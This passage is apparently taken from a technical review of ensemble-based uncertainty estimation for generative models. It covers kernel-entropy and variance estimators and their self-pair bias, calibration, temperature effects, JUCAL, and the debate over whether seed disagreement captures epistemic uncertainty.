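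This leak is largest where outputs vary most. For example, all models might agree perfectly on two questions, one factual and one open-ended. Two answers from the same model have an average similarity of 0.9 on the factual question and 0.1 on the open-ended one. With two answers per model, the estimated variance averages 0.05 for the factual question and 0.45 for the open-ended one, although the true value is zero for both. A user would wrongly conclude that the models know much less about the open-ended question. With 100 answers per model, these averages fall to 0.001 and 0.009.

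The formula printed in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* averages over all pairs of answers, including those that pair an answer with itself. Some of the experiments drew only two answers from each of five models, to match the ten answers used for a single-model score. With two answers, half of the ordered pairs are self-pairs, so the aleatoric score is on average half of what it should be. In any comparison between two different models, the epistemic score is too high by the same amount. For example, if any two separately drawn answers have a similarity of 0.6, whether or not they come from the same model, the aleatoric score should be 0.4 and the epistemic score 0, but the formula gives 0.2 for each. The total score in such a comparison is unaffected, but some of the epistemic score's ability to flag wrong answers could come from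 ordinary variety in each model's answers.

The same leak occurs in nested simulation, which draws several scenarios and runs a random simulation several times in each to estimate how much the average result varies between scenarios. The variance of the scenario averages is too high by the variance within scenarios divided by the number of runs per scenario, as Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011) give an unbiased estimator in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*. When the samples are single numbers and the kernel is k(x, y) = xy, leaving out the self-pairs is equivalent to subtracting an estimate of the leak.

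The correction also changes the best way to divide a growing computing budget between scenarios and runs. Zhang and Chen find that, without the correction, a budget 1,000 times larger should go into 100 times as many scenarios and 10 times as many runs in each, which cuts the mean squared error about 100-fold. With the correction, the number of runs per scenario can stay fixed, and the error falls about 1,000-fold. These results assume that a new scenario takes no more computation than another run. For generative models, a new scenario requires training another model, which usually takes far more computation than generating another output.

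### How many models and how many outputs

Gruber and Buettner show that the variance of their estimator is of order (1/n)(1 + 1/m) for n models and m outputs per model. Adding models therefore brings the estimate as close as desired to the true variance over training runs, even with only two outputs per model. Generating more outputs from the same models is not enough, because it adds no information about how another trained model would behave.

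In the previous section's example, half of the models draw only black squares, the other half draw only white ones, and the true variance is 0.316. With two models, the estimate is 0 if they draw the same colour and 0.632 if they don't, even with a million squares from each. Increasing the number of models from two to ten reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.316 to 0.047.

The number of outputs still matters in practice. Gruber and Buettner trained 32 diffusion models, each on its own set of 60,000 images from InfiMNIST, a program that can generate unlimited distorted handwritten digits. They generated 100 zeros with each model. For various values of n and m, they drew random subsets of n models and m images per model 1,000 times, computed the estimate each time and recorded its standard deviation. For small samples, both n and m had a marked effect. They recommend m ≥ n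 ≥ 10 when a user has no prior information. Since all the subsets came from the same 32 models, the simulation understates the estimate's standard deviation when n is a large share of 32.

A calculation with the identity kernel shows why a balanced design is a reasonable default. The table compares ways of allocating 100 outputs in two extreme cases. In the first, every model gives A and B equally often, so the true variance is 0. In the second, each model gives only A or only B, with equal probability, so the true variance is 0.5.

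| Models × outputs per model | Standard deviation if all models agree | Standard deviation if models are split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 0.014 | 0.500 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.158 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

When the models agree, all the error in the estimate comes from the sampled outputs, so drawing many from each model works best. If each model always repeats a single output, the error comes entirely from which models are in the ensemble. Ten models with ten outputs each work reasonably well in both cases. Two models with 50 outputs each are very good for confirming agreement but very poor for measuring how much training runs differ.

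With only two models, W − B estimates half of the squared MMD between them. *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators* (2019) notes that the standard unbiased estimator of the squared MMD has nearly the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator. It also shows how to estimate that variance from the same samples, with computation that again grows with m². The variance estimate gives error bars for the difference between those two models, but not for the variance over all training runs.

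### A fixed set of members

We often want to know how far apart the members of a particular ensemble are, not how much all possible training runs would vary. Drawing more outputs from those members is then enough, but the estimate converges to a slightly larger value than the variance term in the previous section's exact split.

To see why, let W and B now stand for the exact average similarities within and between the n members. Two draws from the pooled distribution come from the same member with probability 1/n and from different members otherwise. Their average similarity is therefore

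‖P̄‖² = (1/n)W + ((n − 1)/n)B

The variance term, W − ‖P̄‖², equals ((n − 1)/n)(W − B). W − B is therefore larger than the variance term by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two members and 1.11 for ten.

The cause resembles the self-pair problem, except that the pool pairs each model, rather than each output, with itself. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives the sample variance that divides by n as an example of an average over pairs of numbers that includes each number paired with itself.

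The factor doesn't affect how inputs rank if every input has the same number of ensemble members. It matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. It also matters when the entropy and variance terms should add up to the pooled kernel entropy, in which case the estimated variance should be ((n − 1)/n)(W − B).

The smaller version is also the amount by which pooling the members improves the kernel score on that input. The part of the score that depends on the outcome, −2E[k(X, y)], is the same for the pool as for the average member, so subtracting the pool's score from the members' average score leaves W − ‖P̄‖², whatever the outcome. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) uses this identity for the Brier score in a study of El Niño forecasts.

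Suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent. If the answer is yes, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The pool gives "yes" 50 per cent and scores 0.5. The difference of 0.32 is the variance term in the identity, and it is the same if the answer is no. For the log loss, the corresponding gain from pooling is the spread, which the section on text uses for language models.

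### Covariance, correlation and the gain from pooling

Samples also give an estimate of the covariance, which limits the gain from pooling. Suppose somebody saves two snapshots in each of n training runs, one early and one late, and draws m outputs from each snapshot. Write X for outputs of the early snapshots and Y for outputs of the late ones. Gruber and Buettner estimate the covariance as

1/(nm²) × Σ k(X_ij, Y_it) − 1/(n(n − 1)m²) × Σ k(X_ij, Y_st)

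The left-hand sum covers pairs from the same run, and the right-hand sum covers pairs from different runs (i ≠ s). No self-pairs need to be left out because X and Y are separate samples. A positive covariance means that a run's early differences from the other runs persist later. With the identity kernel, if one run gives only A at both snapshots and another gives only B, the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1. If each run has switched to the other letter by the late snapshot, the estimate is 0 − 1 = −1.

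The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. An unbiased variance estimate can be negative, so this product may have no real square root. Gruber and Buettner therefore keep the self-pairs in both variance estimates, which also keeps the correlation between −1 and 1.

However, the leak enters the denominator and makes the estimated correlation too low. If both variances are 0.01 and the covariance is 0.009, the true correlation is 0.9. If outputs of one model have an average similarity of 0.9 and m is 20, the leak adds 0.005 to each variance. As the number of runs grows, the estimate then tends towards 0.009/0.015 = 0.6. Gruber and Buettner state that the correlation estimator converges to the true value as n grows, but by the leak formula m must grow too.

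Together, the variance and covariance predict how much an ensemble will improve on a single model. For n models with equal variances and equal covariances, pooling changes only the variance part of the expected kernel score. By the formula in the previous section, the score falls by

((n − 1)/n) × (variance − covariance)

Gruber and Buettner apply this to the image generator snapshots from the previous section, which required no extra training. They trained 20 models for 40 passes through the data and left out the first 20 passes. After that, the variances were roughly equal to one another, as were the covariances, which the formula requires. With a variance of 0.0052 and a covariance of 0.0049, the predicted gain for n snapshots is about 0.0003 × (1 − 1/n). The gain would be 0.00015 for two snapshots and 0.00027 for ten, and it would never exceed 0.0003.

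The predicted gain is a small difference between two similar numbers, so small errors matter. Rounding alone means the difference could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.0004. The leak from keeping self-pairs could be as large as the whole predicted gain. With 20 images per model, it would add 0.0003 to the variance even if two images from the same model had an average similarity of 0.994.

### What the samples cost

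If each of n models generates m outputs per input, there are nm outputs and nm(nm − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so the number of comparisons grows as m²n². Gruber and Buettner mention estimators whose computation grows only as mn, but advise against them because they perform worse and because generating the outputs usually takes far more computation than comparing them. Outputs are compared only with others for the same input, so the total computation is proportional to the number of inputs.

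| Models × outputs per model | Outputs for one input | Comparisons for one input | Outputs for 10,000 inputs | Comparisons for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10 (entropy term only) | 10 | 45 | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 6 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 45 | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 1,225 | 500,000 | 12.25 million |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 4,950 | 1 million | 49.5 million |
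| 20 × 20 | 400 | 79,800 | 4 million | 798 million |

If an image takes one second to generate, generating ten images from each of ten models takes 100 seconds per input. A test set of 10,000 inputs would take 11.6 days on one processor. With two models and two images each, it would take about 11 hours. Training the models takes additional time.

The number of models and outputs needed depends on whether the user wants one estimate for the whole test set or one for each input. Suppose two models both give A and B equally often on every input. With two outputs from each model, the unbiased estimate for a single input has a standard deviation of 0.43, so it is almost useless. Averaging over 10,000 inputs reduces the standard deviation to 0.004, so even this small sample is enough to show clearly that the two models agree. If self-pairs were included, the average would be close to 0.25, and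 adding more inputs would not bring it closer to zero. Deciding which individual inputs to trust requires a larger sample for each input. With ten such models and ten outputs from each, the standard deviation for a single input falls to 0.025.

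## What the entropy term measures

Estimating one model's kernel entropy requires only the within-model average from the previous section, not an ensemble. Gruber and Buettner's algorithm takes several outputs for one input, optionally converts them to embeddings, and returns minus the average similarity over all pairs of distinct outputs. Three outputs with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 give an estimate of −0.47. Ten outputs are enough for a rough value. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often, its true kernel entropy under the identity kernel is −0.5, and estimates from ten outputs have a standard deviation of 0.07.

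The entropy term describes the model, which may differ from the world. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and people give them equally often. One member of an ensemble gives A 90 per cent of the time and another gives it 60 per cent. The table lists each kernel entropy plus 1, which is the probability that two draws differ.

| Quantity | Probability that two draws differ |
|---|---|
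| True noise | 0.50 |
| Kernel entropy of the first member | 0.18 |
| Kernel entropy of the second member | 0.48 |
| Entropy term (average over both members) | 0.33 |

Strictly, only the true noise is aleatoric uncertainty. In their image and speech experiments, Gruber and Buettner computed kernel entropy from a single model to stay close to practical conditions. In this example, a single model could give 0.18 or 0.48, depending on which one somebody trained. Averaging over models evens out these differences, but the average is still well below the true noise.

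### The argument for the aleatoric reading

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual argument. If we suppose that one model is correct, there is nothing left to learn about how likely each outcome is, so no epistemic uncertainty remains and the model's entropy must be aleatoric. Since we don't know which model is correct, we average the entropy over the plausible ones. Gruber likewise describes a classifier's probabilities as a prediction of aleatoric uncertainty.

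The argument assumes that the model is correct. Its conclusion applies to the real world only if the model's distribution matches the true one, the sampling settings leave that distribution unchanged, and the kernel responds to the differences that matter.

### Models that are too narrow or too vague

A model that has collapsed to one output violates the first premise. It looks certain even when many outputs would have been right, as do the models that draw only grey squares. Gruber and Buettner produced such a case by cutting the number of zeros in each training set of their digit generators from roughly 6,000 to about 60. The generators failed on zeros, but the variance kept falling during training and only the bias rose.

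The opposite failure is a model that is vague about a fact with one answer. Even a perfectly rational learner can be in this position. Suppose somebody considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each toss. The coin in fact has two heads, so the true noise is zero. Treating the plausible probabilities as members of an ensemble gives these values:

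| Heads seen | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.36 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 0.07 bits | 0.006 bits |

All the uncertainty in this table comes from lack of knowledge, and more tosses remove it. Yet the supposedly aleatoric part is larger than the epistemic part in every row. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives the values in the top row and points out that a learner who knows nothing can only say that the true noise lies between 0 and 1 bit, so a single estimate of 0.72 suggests knowledge the learner doesn't have.

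Neural networks show the same pattern. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average member entropy fell from 0.71 with 1 per cent of the training images to 0.048 with all of them. They used the same test photographs each time, so the true noise in those photographs can't have changed. The mutual information rose from 0.23 with 1 per cent of the images to 0.33 with 2 per cent, then fell to 0.07 with all of them.

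The split also depends on the method. With 1 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, a seed ensemble gave 0.034 for the aleatoric part and 0.017 for the epistemic part. The Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network, gave 0.009 and 0.77. An undertrained model's predictions can also be too narrow instead of too vague, as in the speech experiments, where low entropy went with high error.

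### Temperature and guidance

Programs that run language models usually let the user set a temperature T. At each step, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them before rescaling, which favours the likelier tokens. Gruber and Buettner sampled their answers at 0.5, following earlier work. That is acceptable for their purpose of predicting which answers are wrong, but the entropy is then that of a sharper distribution than the one the model learned.

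The sharpening affects some questions more than others. The next table shows the probability that two one-token answers differ.

| Probabilities the model learned | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60%, 20% and 20% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The question with three answers has higher entropy than the question with two equally likely answers at temperature 1, but lower entropy at 0.5. The effect of temperature accumulates over longer answers. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of ten steps, and the only alternative has 0.1, the model gives the most likely answer 35 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5.

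Lowering the temperature can also move uncertainty from one term to the other. Suppose one member answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. With the identity kernel, the probability that two draws from the same member differ is 0.48, and the variance term is 0.02. At temperature 0.5 these become 0.43 and 0.07. The pooled distribution is evenly split at both temperatures, so the total stays at 0.5. The variance term is almost four times as large, even though the members' parameters haven't changed.

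Image generators have a comparable setting called guidance, which makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each denoising step, the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. In the ideal case, guidance of strength s makes the density of pictures proportional to

p(x | prompt)^s / p(x)^(s − 1)

where p(x) is the density without a prompt and s = 1 means no guidance. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly.

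Suppose a model outputs single numbers instead of pictures, and they follow a normal distribution with variance 1 given the prompt and variance 4 without it. Guidance of strength 4 reduces the variance given the prompt to 0.31. With the RBF kernel and g = 1, this lowers the kernel entropy from −0.45 to −0.67. For two such ensemble members whose means given the prompt differ by 1, guidance raises the variance term from 0.04 to 0.17. Strong guidance should therefore make a prompt that allows many pictures look like one that allows few, and magnify any disagreement between members about which pictures those are.

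To estimate noise, one should therefore sample at temperature 1 without guidance. To measure how varied a finished product's outputs will be, one should keep the product's settings, but the result is weak evidence of how many outputs would be right.

### Which differences the kernel registers

A question whose one correct answer can be phrased in many ways tests the third premise. Suppose a model answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" equally often. The identity kernel treats these as three different answers and gives a kernel entropy of −0.33. If a kernel on embeddings instead gives each pair of different phrasings a similarity of 0.95, the kernel entropy is −0.97, close to the minimum of −1.

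Both entropy values can be right, because the true noise also depends on the kernel. People phrase this answer in many ways, so even a perfect model would have high entropy with the identity kernel. But that value doesn't help a user who only wants to know the city.

The opposite error, treating different answers as similar, is more dangerous. If a model recommends a dose of 5 mg half the time and 50 mg the other half, the two sentences differ by one character, and an embedding network may well place them close together. With a similarity of 0.95, the kernel entropy is −0.975, so the model looks slightly more certain about the dose than about Paris. Drawing more samples will not correct this. Grouping answers by meaning, which the section on text covers, also requires deciding which differences matter.

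### Calibration and its limits

One way to address the first premise is to check the model's probabilities against outcomes. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, "yes" should be the right answer for 70 per cent of the inputs where the model gives it a probability of 70 per cent.

However, a model can be calibrated without knowing much. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that ignores the text so far and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. This model is perfectly calibrated. In a simpler case, the answer is "yes" for half of all questions and "no" for the rest, and the right answer can always be determined from the question. A model that always assigns 50 per cent to each answer is calibrated and has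 an entropy of 1 bit, although the true noise is zero.

They derive how much of a calibrated model's entropy is ignorance. Write X for the input, Y for the outcome and q for the model's prediction. Averaged over inputs,

average entropy of the predictions = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

H(Y | X) is the true noise. I(Y; X | q) is the information about the outcome that is in the input but missing from the prediction. For the model that always predicts 50 per cent, the noise is 0 bits and the missing information is 1 bit.

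Kernel entropy obeys the same rule. Let P be the model's distribution for an input and Q the true one. Calibration means that, among inputs with the same P, the average of Q is P. The differences Q − P then average to zero for each P, so expanding the square gives

average of −‖P‖² = average of −‖Q‖² + average of ‖P − Q‖²

A calibrated model's kernel entropy is therefore on average too high by its squared MMD from the truth. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the entropy term is too low when the members are unbiased, because calibration is a different condition. Members are unbiased if their predictions, averaged over training runs, match the truth for each input. A model is calibrated if each prediction it makes matches the average truth over the inputs that receive that prediction. Models that each draw only black or only white squares can be unbiased, but they are not calibrated,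 because each gives probability 1 to a colour that comes up only half the time.

For language models, calibration is often the better approximation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 checkpoints from four families of open models, which reduced the loss on new text by less than 0.34 per cent. The entropy of such a model's next-token predictions therefore probably overestimates the noise by about as much as the model still has to learn.

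Under a stricter condition, higher-order calibration, the average member entropy equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs with the same prediction, though not necessarily for each input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) considers this condition for predictors that, like ensembles, give a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution must match how the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same prediction. For example, an ensemble might make the same prediction for a set of questions, half of which are certainly "yes" and half certainly "no". If the ensemble is higher-order calibrated, half its members will be certain of "yes" and half of "no". The average member entropy will then be zero, which is the true noise.

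Checking this condition takes more than one outcome per input. For some entropy functions, two are enough.

### Ignorance inside the entropy term

An ensemble does not solve the problem of a model that always predicts 50 per cent. If every member makes that prediction, the members do not disagree, and the full one bit of uncertainty due to ignorance appears in the entropy term. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make this argument for language models in general. Members of the same size share the errors that come from being too small, so the average member entropy includes epistemic uncertainty that comparing the members cannot reveal.

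For calibrated members, the entropy term also includes epistemic uncertainty that they don't share. Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, and all four combinations of the two animals are equally common. One member detects only cats and the other only dogs. Each gives "yes" a probability of zero if its own animal is missing and 50 per cent otherwise. Both members are calibrated, and the true noise is zero because the photograph settles the answer. Yet the average member entropy is 0.5 bits, while the mutual information averages 0.16 bits.

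Combining the kernel rule for calibrated models with the ensemble identity shows how the parts add up. Averaged over inputs,

entropy term = noise + squared MMD from the pool to the truth + variance term

The entropy term already includes all of the variance term. Adding the two to get the total uncertainty counts the members' disagreement twice, so a pool of calibrated members is less certain than it should be.

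### Objections to the two measures

Wimmer and colleagues also object to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, concluding that it measures conflict between the plausible probabilities rather than ignorance. If every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which represents complete ignorance, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If only 0 and 1 are plausible, and equally so, randomness in the outcome has been ruled out, yet the mutual information is 1 bit, its maximum.

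Heiss and colleagues reply that confident disagreement between ensemble members seldom reflects such knowledge in practice. Common kinds of neural network tend to make nearly certain predictions far from their training data, so confident disagreement usually means that the input is unfamiliar. They suggest treating any value above 0.28 bits in this two-answer case as high and not reading much into differences above that threshold. This is enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, but not to compare values at the top of the scale.

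Another objection is that mutual information depends on where beliefs are centred as well as on how spread out they are. It is 0.039 bits if the plausible probabilities run evenly from 30 to 70 per cent, and 0.043 bits if they run evenly from 45 to 85 per cent. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the two values should be equal. With the identity kernel they are, because the variance term, which is twice the variance of the plausible probabilities, is 0.027 in both cases. The objection about conflict still applies to the kernel version, which gives 0.17 when every probability is plausible and 0.5 when only 0 and 1 are.

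Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a learner has seen any data, both the total and the epistemic uncertainty should arguably be at their maximum. If they share a scale, they are then equal, which leaves no aleatoric uncertainty even if the outcome is random. With ideal measures, the total minus the epistemic part would therefore be only a lower bound on the noise. The average member entropy is not a lower bound, since it exceeded the noise for the two-headed coin.

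Part of the trouble is that the aleatoric estimate from an overly simple model includes the model's approximation error, as Heiss and colleagues concede. They argue that the problem vanishes with expressive enough models, because large neural networks can approximate practically any function. But training may not find the right function even if the network can represent it. The CIFAR-10 networks had about 64 million parameters each, and their entropy was still far too high when there were few training images.

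*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) finds that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for several quantities: the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the entropy a model would still predict after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the current ensemble members. Under certain assumptions, the average member entropy is the best estimate, in squared error, of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. But it is best only according to the model's own beliefs, so it can be far off when data are scarce. The paper confirms this with models simple enough for exact calculation.

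They propose starting from the decision that the prediction serves. The loss for that decision determines the measure of uncertainty, and the reducible part is how much that uncertainty is expected to fall after new data is collected in a stated way. Estimating this is also inexact in practice, because it requires simulating future data with the current model. They do not dismiss mutual information. Selecting training examples by mutual information worked better than selecting them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. They attribute this to mutual information tracking what the model would learn from the next few observations, which matters more for selecting examples.

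*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small example that epistemic uncertainty is reducible only relative to a source of data. A hidden coin toss fixes the answer to question B, but all the training data concern question A, whose answers are unrelated to the toss. The mutual information for question B stays at 1 bit however much of the same data one adds, while a single example of question B reduces it to zero. If a small share of the training data does concern question B, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to that share. A high variance term therefore does not mean that more of the same data will help.

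### Calibrating the two terms separately

Ordinary calibration adjusts the pooled prediction with one temperature, which makes every prediction more certain or every prediction less certain. That can't repair an ensemble whose entropy term is too high and whose disagreement is too low. Heiss and colleagues expect this combination when training penalises complex models too strongly. Their method, JUCAL, uses two constants instead. It works on logits, the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. With f_m for the logits of member m and f̄ for their average, the new logits are

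(f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)) / c₁

The constant c₁ is a temperature applied to each member and mainly changes the entropy term. The constant c₂ scales the members' distances from their average and mainly changes the disagreement. JUCAL tries a grid of values and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out labeled examples.

For a yes-or-no question, the logits reduce to a single number, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose two members have log-odds of 3 and 1, or probabilities of 95 and 73 per cent. The pooled probability is 84 per cent. With c₂ = 3 and c₁ = 1, the log-odds become 5 and −1, and the pooled probability falls to 63 per cent. If both members have log-odds of 2, c₂ changes nothing and the pooled probability stays at 88 per cent, so the method can make an ensemble less certain only where its members disagree.

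Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify text, using six datasets, each at full size and at a tenth of it. JUCAL reduced the log loss by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five members with JUCAL did better than fifty with a single temperature. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also behaved more as theory suggests. With ensembles of fifty, the epistemic part was smaller with the full training data than with a tenth of it on all six datasets, while the aleatoric part did not fall systematically.

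This is encouraging, but the log loss depends only on the pooled prediction, and different splits between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can produce the same pooled prediction. JUCAL never compares the entropy term with the true noise. It also cannot detect ignorance that all members share. If every member predicts 50 per cent for every input, their logits are all zero and neither of JUCAL's constants has any effect. The method also needs logits and a fixed list of classes, and an image generator provides neither for a whole picture. Heiss and colleagues leave the extension to chatbots for future work.

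## What the members must differ in

The variance in the kernel-score theorem covers everything random about training, including the sampling of the training data. To estimate all of it, an ensemble would need a new data set for every member. Gruber and Buettner could do this for their digit generators because InfiMNIST supplies unlimited images. Most applications have only one data set, so the members must differ in something else, and the ensemble's variance then measures only the part of the theorem's variance that comes from that difference.

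Suppose that the data set and the random seed are the only things that vary. Write P̂ for the output distribution of one trained model and P̂_D for the average over all seeds on data set D. Expanding the square as before gives

E‖P̂ − E[P̂]‖² = E‖P̂_D − E[P̂]‖² + E‖P̂ − P̂_D‖²

On the right, E‖P̂_D − E[P̂]‖² is the effect of the data set and E‖P̂ − P̂_D‖² is the effect of the seed. For example, models trained on one data set might answer "yes" 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the seed, and models trained on a second data set might do so 50 or 30 per cent of the time. If all four cases are equally likely, the identity kernel gives a total variance of 0.10, of which 0.08 comes from the data set and 0.02 from the seed. Someone who varies the seed on only one of the data sets will find only the 0.02.

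### Kinds of ensemble

A bootstrap ensemble simulates new data sets by resampling the existing one. In the classic version, each member trains on n examples drawn with replacement from the n available. This leaves out any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead give every example a random weight, because they expect neural networks to fit better when trained on all the data.

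In a seed ensemble, the initial weights seem to matter more than the order of the data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in small language models, changing both raised disagreement by only about 4 per cent over changing the initial weights alone.

Methods that take less compute share more between members. In late branching, one model trains part of the way, then several copies of it continue on the remaining data in different orders. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W of a pretrained model and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, so training changes only A and B. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an inner dimension (the rank) of 8, training changes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Each adapter trained this way can serve as a member. Dropout uses only one set of weights and switches off a random selection of the network's units on every run, and each run counts as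 a member.

Many language models contain sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Experts are a poor substitute for ensemble members because they train together to reduce a single loss and the router sends them different tokens. Two experts may therefore differ because they specialise, not because the answer is in doubt.

| Kind of ensemble | What differs | What the members share |
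|---|---|---|
| Separate data sets | Data and seed | Source of the data, architecture |
| Bootstrap | Weight of each example, usually also the seed | Collected examples, architecture |
| Seeds | Initial weights, data order | Data set, architecture |
| Late branches | Order of the remaining data | Data set, architecture, initial weights, early training |
| Adapters | Small added matrices | The whole pretrained model |
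| Dropout | Which units are off | All trained weights |
| Experts in one network | Part of the network | One training run and one loss |

### What disagreement between seeds measures

Jain and Bates argue that seed ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty. They define it as the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters of a Bayesian model, given the training data. With n training examples and natural logarithms, this is approximately

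(1/2n) Σ σ_k²/p_k

where p_k is the true probability of answer k and σ_k²/n is the variance of its estimate. For a coin, σ_k² is p(1 − p) for both answers and the sum is 1, so the mutual information is 1/(2n), which is 0.72/n bits. Their main theorem concerns bootstrap ensembles. As n grows, the ratio of the Bayesian value to the mutual information of a bootstrap ensemble tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that enough data would identify the right parameters. Predictions must also depend smoothly on the parameters, the Bayesian prior must not rule out the truth, and training on each reweighted data set must reach the best fit almost exactly. Jain and Bates concede that the first two conditions are doubtful for neural networks.

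They then split the bootstrap estimate into a resampling part and a seed part, using entropies instead of the squared distances in the formula above. To measure both parts for CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted data sets and another 25 on the original data. The next table gives the slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

| Task | Training examples | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary seed ensemble relative to seed part |
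|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The seed part thus makes up about 90 per cent of the estimate for CIFAR-10 and 60 per cent for skin lesions. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because an average over 25 seeds still contains some seed noise, which is counted in the resampling part, as in nested simulation. This adds roughly 0.04 (1/25) to the ratio for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet, where the average is over ten seeds.

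However, the theorem does not imply that seeds dominate. That is an experimental finding about networks whose training ends at different solutions. If training always reaches the best fit almost exactly and the data determine that fit uniquely, the seed hardly matters: its part of the estimate shrinks faster than 1/n, and in the limit the resampling part makes up the whole estimate. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and averaged 83 per cent accuracy, against 89 per cent for their pool, so longer training might well change the proportions.

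Young reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that disagreement between seeds reflects the training procedure and not the true epistemic uncertainty. One of Young's theorems covers networks that train on many simulated worlds and then make predictions in a new world from a small data set. It assumes that the network can represent the best possible prediction, that this prediction is unique, and that enough training brings every seed to it. It also requires the measure of disagreement to be bounded, continuous, and zero for identical members. Under these assumptions, disagreement falls to zero with training, however large the true epistemic uncertainty is.

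Young tested this with a noisy version of the hidden coin toss from the previous section. The toss determines whether the probability of a "yes" to question B is 90 or 10 per cent, and the data from that world contain no clue about the toss. An ensemble that represented both possibilities would have half its members at 90 per cent and half at 10, with a mutual information of 0.53 bits. But trained networks all learn to predict 50 per cent, the best single prediction. In ensembles of eight small networks, the mutual information fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training.

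The other theorem covers linear models that have more weights than training examples and fit noiseless data exactly by gradient descent. One such model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Training determines w₁ but never changes w₂, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, each ensemble member predicts its initial w₂. If the initial weights have variance α², so do these predictions.

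In general, the members' variance is α²r, where α is a setting chosen before training and r is the squared length of the part of the input that the training examples leave undetermined. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the correct variance is τ²r. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². In Young's experiment with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula for the members' variance had a median error of 1.9 per cent.

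But the factor (α/τ)² is the same for every input, so disagreement in this case ranks inputs exactly as the correct variance does, even though its scale is arbitrary. The theorem therefore supports Young's conclusion about the size of the disagreement, but not about which inputs have more of it.

The theorems do not conflict, because their assumptions differ. Jain and Bates assume that enough data will identify the right parameters. This fails for the hidden toss, which no amount of data about question A can identify, and for the 60 weights, which 20 examples can't determine. Where their assumptions hold, seeds account for a vanishing share of the epistemic uncertainty, which is close to what Young proves for thoroughly trained networks.

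The dispute is over how to interpret the experiments. Jain and Bates say that seeds account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, but they mean most of the bootstrap estimate, and their proof that this estimate is correct does not cover the networks they trained. They had no true value to compare the estimate with, and Young had one only in toy problems.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Given only data on question A, no further training can improve on a prediction of 50 per cent for question B. If aleatoric uncertainty means whatever remains for a given set of inputs, the networks should agree, and the hidden toss belongs in the entropy term. Young calls it epistemic because one observation from elsewhere would resolve it.

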